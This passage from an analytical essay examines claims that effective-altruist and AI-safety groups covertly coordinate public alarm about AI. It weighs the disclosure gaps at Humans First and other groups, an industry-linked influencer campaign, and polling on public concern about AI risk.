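There is also direct evidence against tight coordination. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reports that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of AI safety organisations each had to decide separately whether to respond and what to say. It says they duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted one another in public. Founders Pledge was arguing that the field needs better political organisation, so it had a reason to emphasise the disorder. Critics also have a reason to keep watching, because a funder wants the groups to coordinate better and they may eventually do so.

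### Humans First and the disclosure failures

Humans First comes closest to astroturfing. It describes itself as a "nonpartisan social movement" that gives everyday people control over the future of AI. It holds town halls and supports state laws such as an AI bill of rights. According to The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated it in California while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. The newsletter found neither man on the group's website. It also reports that the group's early Instagram account featured almost only staff from allied organisations.

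If this account from a hostile source is accurate, professional campaigners started a "movement of everyday people" and left their own names off it, which is a failure of disclosure. A defender could answer that every movement has founders and that ordinary people may have joined since. Joe Allen, the former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, was also publicly a co-founder, and he does not fit the usual picture of an effective altruist. Determining whether Humans First is a genuine movement would require knowing who pays for the town halls and how many people attend unpaid.

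Much of the rest of The Dossier's case is weak. It calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" without citing any proposal by the group to control what people can say. It portrays the group as a creation of the effective altruist left because Coefficient has given the Center for AI Safety more than $12 million. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has become one of effective altruism's harshest critics. The Dossier also calls the Future of Life Institute "EA-funded", though the institute's largest gifts came from Musk and Vitalik Buterin.

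Elsewhere in the network, most of the documented secrecy concerns donors. The gaps include:

- Public First Action, which doesn't have to name the people who provided most of its money;
- the Horizon Institute, which receives millions through donor-advised funds;
- the AI Policy Institute, whose backers were anonymous;
- Moskovitz and Tuna, who haven't named the nonprofit that received their stake in Anthropic.

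All of this appears to be legal, and none of it shows that a donor ordered a campaign. But it leaves outsiders unable to rule that out, and the groups could fix most of the problem by publishing names.

*Pacing the Frontier* is a much weaker example of concealment. The letter named its organisers, and Encode lists its funders. Wang built the rest of the chain from campaign finance records, a LinkedIn profile, posts on the EA Forum and the Forecasting Research Institute's own list of its funders. If anyone meant to hide these links, they were careless to leave so much on public websites. Few readers will look up an organiser's career, however, and the letter could easily have included a sentence about Hedley's and Adler's backgrounds.

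The industry's allies have a worse documented record of hidden coordination. Model Republic linked some of the mostly undisclosed influencer campaigns, which included attacks on "AI doomers", to Innovation Council Action, a group with undisclosed donors and ties to one of Trump's AI advisers. Some of the outrage about covert effective altruist influence therefore seems to have been part of an undisclosed campaign.

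### Whether the concern is real

People can organise, secretly or openly, around true or false beliefs. Doctors and charities organised for decades to warn people about smoking, with funders, slogans and friendly politicians, and smoking did cause cancer. Proof that effective altruists had written every word of *Pacing the Frontier* would affect how much weight to give the signatures, but it wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. That depends on what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them.

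In the *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans, or well over 150 million adults, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. By comparison, Giving What We Can has little more than 10,000 members. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks. But the poll can't show where the worry came from. The poll appeared in September, after a summer of warnings, and a small network can persuade a large public if enough journalists repeat what it says.

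Better evidence comes from people who reached their concerns by another route. *AI’s Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on the economic and social disruption that AI may bring, a week before OpenAI disclosed its incident. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a prominent voice on the subject, thought AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade. He also doubts that AI will do much for productivity, so he is not repeating a company's sales pitch. After Coxon resigned, *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* (Cheng, 2026) argued that talk of extinction was a distraction from the need to oversee the companies, which shows that someone can reject the movement's central fear and still want much of the same regulation.

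Even The Dossier accepts that conservatives such as Bannon and Glenn Beck probably hold their doubts about AI sincerely and came to them through religion and distrust of Silicon Valley. It says the coalition's organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Much political campaigning does the same, and it is very different from manufacturing a panic.

The network probably influences the fear of extinction more than other concerns about AI. People can see layoffs, data centres and chatbots for themselves, but they have to hear about superintelligence from others. For years they usually heard about it from rationalists or effective altruists. By 2026 they could also hear about it from the chief executive of an AI company, a Nobel laureate or a researcher who had just quit, and only some of these people owed the idea to the movement.
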